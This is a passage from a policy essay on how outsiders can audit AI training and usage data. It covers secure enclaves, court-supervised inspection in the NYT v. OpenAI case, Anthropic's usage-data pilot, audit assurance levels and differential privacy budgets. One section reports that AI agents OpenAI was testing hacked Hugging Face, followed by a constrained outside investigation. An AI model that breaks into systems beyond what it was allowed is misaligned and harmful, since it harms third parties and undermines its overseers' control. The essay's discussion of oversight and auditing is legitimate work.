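OpenMined has since tried a partial solution with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which a secure enclave, a form of trusted hardware, held a model and a set of biology questions. Neither side could see the other's material, and the enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. However, the model was GPT-2 and the questions were already public, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

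If a developer ran an auditor's searches this way, the certificate would still not show that it had loaded the whole corpus.

The French video platform Dailymotion has also let outside researchers use remote queries to test whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They never saw the underlying data, but found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive content.

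Dailymotion had approved the question, though. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's system so far, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest that the law should require companies to cooperate with important research. A simpler improvement would be to publish a list of the questions the developer refused.

### Inspection under a court order

Courts can force a developer to answer. In 2024, OpenAI let outsiders view its training data for the first time, according to Futurism. They represented the authors Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay, who were suing the company over copyright, and they had to use an offline computer in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. TechStory adds that visitors had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could not bring phones or cameras. They could take notes on a computer in the room but could not copy training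 data into them, and OpenAI's representatives supervised the transfer of the notes at the end of each day. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the inspection rules after both sides had agreed to them.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which are also suing OpenAI, got two virtual machines (simulated computers) to search the training data for their articles. According to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024. On November 14, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results on one of the machines. The company recovered most of the data, but *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that the publishers still had to redo weeks of work.

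In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company spent two years hiding its ability to search its training data and chat logs for their work, and that they learned of this ability only when an OpenAI employee testified a second time (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the filing). They also seek legal fees, including for the time their lawyers and experts spent reviewing the material (The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026)). If the allegation is true, inspectors with a court's backing spent many hours on searches that the developer could have run for them. An auditor should therefore ask early which search tools the developer's own staff use.

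#### Who should run the search?

OpenAI and the publishers also disagreed about 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) proposed to find the relevant ones itself by looking for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. As in a remote query, the developer would search the data and hand over only the results. In another letter, quoted by Willison (2025), the company objected to the "wholesale production of personal information".

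The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations in anonymised form, and a district judge upheld the order. According to a Bloomberg Law report quoted by Currier, she said that no case law required her to choose the least burdensome option. A court can overrule a developer that wants to search the data itself, but users who have nothing to do with the lawsuit then lose some privacy.

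The public learns little from these inspections. One court order sealed even the size of a dataset that OpenAI considers proprietary, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The New York Times (2026), which is a party to the case, reports that the second round of employee testimony is largely redacted in the public record. Court cases are also slow. The newspaper sued in 2023, and the two sides presented their arguments for a ruling without a trial in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). They were still waiting for a ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

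### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

The closest working example at a frontier developer involves chatbot conversations rather than training data. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

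The researchers wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answered them for each conversation in a sample. Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) then grouped the answers. The researchers received only descriptions of the groups and the number of conversations in each.

Anthropic's contracts let it review the results for user privacy, confidential company information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules. It had no other say over the findings. According to Anthropic's appendix, the company altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and briefly told the researchers why. It then published the same data the researchers had received. The public therefore learned, for example, that in over half of the conversations in the Stanford study, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude.

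Checking the labels was harder. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do so because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The groups practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude normally handles, so some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results in the real study. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive.

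#### What would be different for a training corpus?

Supervised access would make some checks easier. An auditor could read public web pages to check their labels, which would avoid the main weakness of the pilot. A random sample would also be enough for broad questions about the data mix. With 250,000 documents, an auditor could measure a share of 8% to within about 0.1 percentage points. But in a corpus of 3 billion documents, any particular book would have only a one in 12,000 chance of being in that sample, so checking provenance claims would require searching the whole corpus.

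Privacy would be harder to protect in training data. Anthropic can require a minimum number of accounts in each group, but a developer often can't tell who wrote a web page. Anthropic also draws a new sample from a new period for each study, and argues that this stops people from combining several studies to identify someone. A model's corpus is fixed, so repeated searches of the whole corpus would cover the same people's documents each time.

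The developer's right to remove confidential information would also matter much more in an audit of training data. Few of the findings about Claude's users were company secrets, but developers regard their data mix as a trade secret. Under the same contract, a developer could remove most of the figures an auditor wanted to publish.

### Auditors inside the company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier audits that would give auditors deeper access. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each higher level gives auditors more access to training data and has a higher rough cost estimate.

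| Level | Access to training data | Length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about its training processes | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Parts of the data | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The data itself | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | The data itself, with records that reveal tampering | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

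At level 1, an auditor would mostly have to take the company's word for its data mix. At level 2, the auditor could measure the mix in the parts provided, but would have to assume that those parts were representative and that the company was not deceiving anyone. An auditor would need level 3 to search for a pirated library that the company had not mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every developer followed this advice, auditors might still not see a whole corpus. The proposal describes level 3 as at least very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible, although it suggests both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment.

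Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices to protect its secrets. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", which are isolated places for analysing sensitive information. They also use "clean teams", whose members see the information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes its regulator would get the full version.

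#### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in 2026 shows how limited such access can be in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

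- The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total.
- They could investigate seven agreed questions.
- They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.
- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but could request data from it.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation.

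The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published that July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. It also suggested removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

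METR's researchers still learned a lot from the investigation. OpenAI provided about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, and invited the researchers back twice when they found gaps in the data. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the redactions noted there. But the researchers write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

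### Differential privacy as a filter on the auditor's report

An auditor with full access could study exact figures in confidence and apply differential privacy only to the figures it publishes. The developer would then not have to inspect each number for privacy risks, and the auditor could ask as many confidential follow-up questions as it liked.

The privacy budget would limit the published answers. Suppose the auditor has a total of ε = 2, with the document as the privacy unit, and divides it equally among overlapping counts. Under the basic composition rule, the noise grows in proportion to the number of counts:

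| Counts published | Epsilon for each | 95% of errors are within |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 30 documents |
| 200 | 0.01 | 300 documents |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 documents |

Follow-up questions are harder to answer accurately because they tend to be narrower than the first ones. An auditor might find 40,000 toxic documents in Maltese, then ask which sites they came from, and then which years. An error of 300 would barely affect the first figure but could be larger than the count for one site in one year. The auditor should therefore save part of the privacy budget for questions that nobody thought of at the start. Once the budget has run out, the auditor can still investigate in private but can't publish more figures from the same data without weakening the guarantee.

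*Synopsis*, the system for finding trends in private messages, offers two ways to stretch a budget. It was built for journalists, who see only protected answers. They can ask whether a count exceeds a threshold, and pay only when the answer is yes. The standard method works like this for a count of documents:

1. Add Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to the threshold, and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add new noise with a scale of 4/ε to the true count and compare it with the noisy threshold.
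3. If the count is lower, answer "no" and move on to the next question.
4. If it is higher, answer "yes" and stop. Continuing after this uses more of the budget.

Any number of "no" answers uses no more of the privacy budget than one, because adding or removing a document changes each count by at most 1. Moving the secret threshold by 1 would offset all those changes, so the noise on the threshold protects the whole series. At ε = 0.1, an auditor could ask, for each of 1,000 sensitive topics, whether the corpus has more than 10,000 documents on it. The largest noise across the 1,000 answers would typically be about 260 documents, so an occasional topic just below the threshold would get a wrong "yes".

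*Synopsis* also lets journalists ask unlimited questions that get approximate answers. It adds noise once to a numerical representation of each message and computes these answers from the noisy versions, so they use no more of the privacy budget. They are less accurate and tend to be too high, so an auditor might use them to explore the data and save the budget for precise figures.

#### What the filter can miss

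An auditor who has seen the raw data can reveal something just by choosing what to publish. Suppose the auditor notices one woman's blog about her addiction and publishes a noisy count of its pages. The noise may hide the number of pages, but the existence of the count shows that the blog is in the corpus. To keep the privacy guarantee, the auditor would have to choose the published tables before seeing the data, or base later choices only on noisy results. One solution is to have one team study the raw data and report in confidence while another chooses the public tables without seeing that data, as companies do in mergers.

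The filter also works only on numbers, so somebody still has to review quotations and written accounts for private information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and the researchers paraphrased other passages.

An auditor may need to publish only a verdict, such as "the developer's figure for non-English text is correct to within one percentage point". In a large corpus, one person's documents could change this verdict only if the error were almost exactly one point. The verdict would therefore reveal very little about anyone, and would give readers a reason to believe a figure they can't check.

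### Would auditors still need a published table?

Most advocates of access want it in addition to published information. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, who tested audits with noisy totals, also treat published statistics as a minimum. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in publishing its own analyses, says that analyses from AI labs "often answer the lab's questions" and are not enough for independent research. A table of statistics about training data has the same weakness if the developer chooses the categories.

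However, few people get supervised access. Anthropic chose three groups that it already knew and trusted. A novelist or a small language community is unlikely to get six days at OpenAI, but either could use a public table to decide what to ask an auditor to investigate.

Companies object that access could expose trade secrets and personal information. To look for a compromise, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different resources in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* When auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups, asking the model more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing its inner workings. Access mattered more for detecting manipulation of the audit. The experiments concerned models rather than training data, but they suggest a company could sometimes offer more answers in place of deeper access. If those answers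 were differentially private, providing more of them would use up more of the privacy budget.

The security objection also has some force. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an auditor that held copies of several companies' corpora would be a far more attractive target. This is a good reason to keep the raw data on the developer's computers and run the auditor's queries there. Beers and Toner argue that the tools now available mean companies can't treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access.
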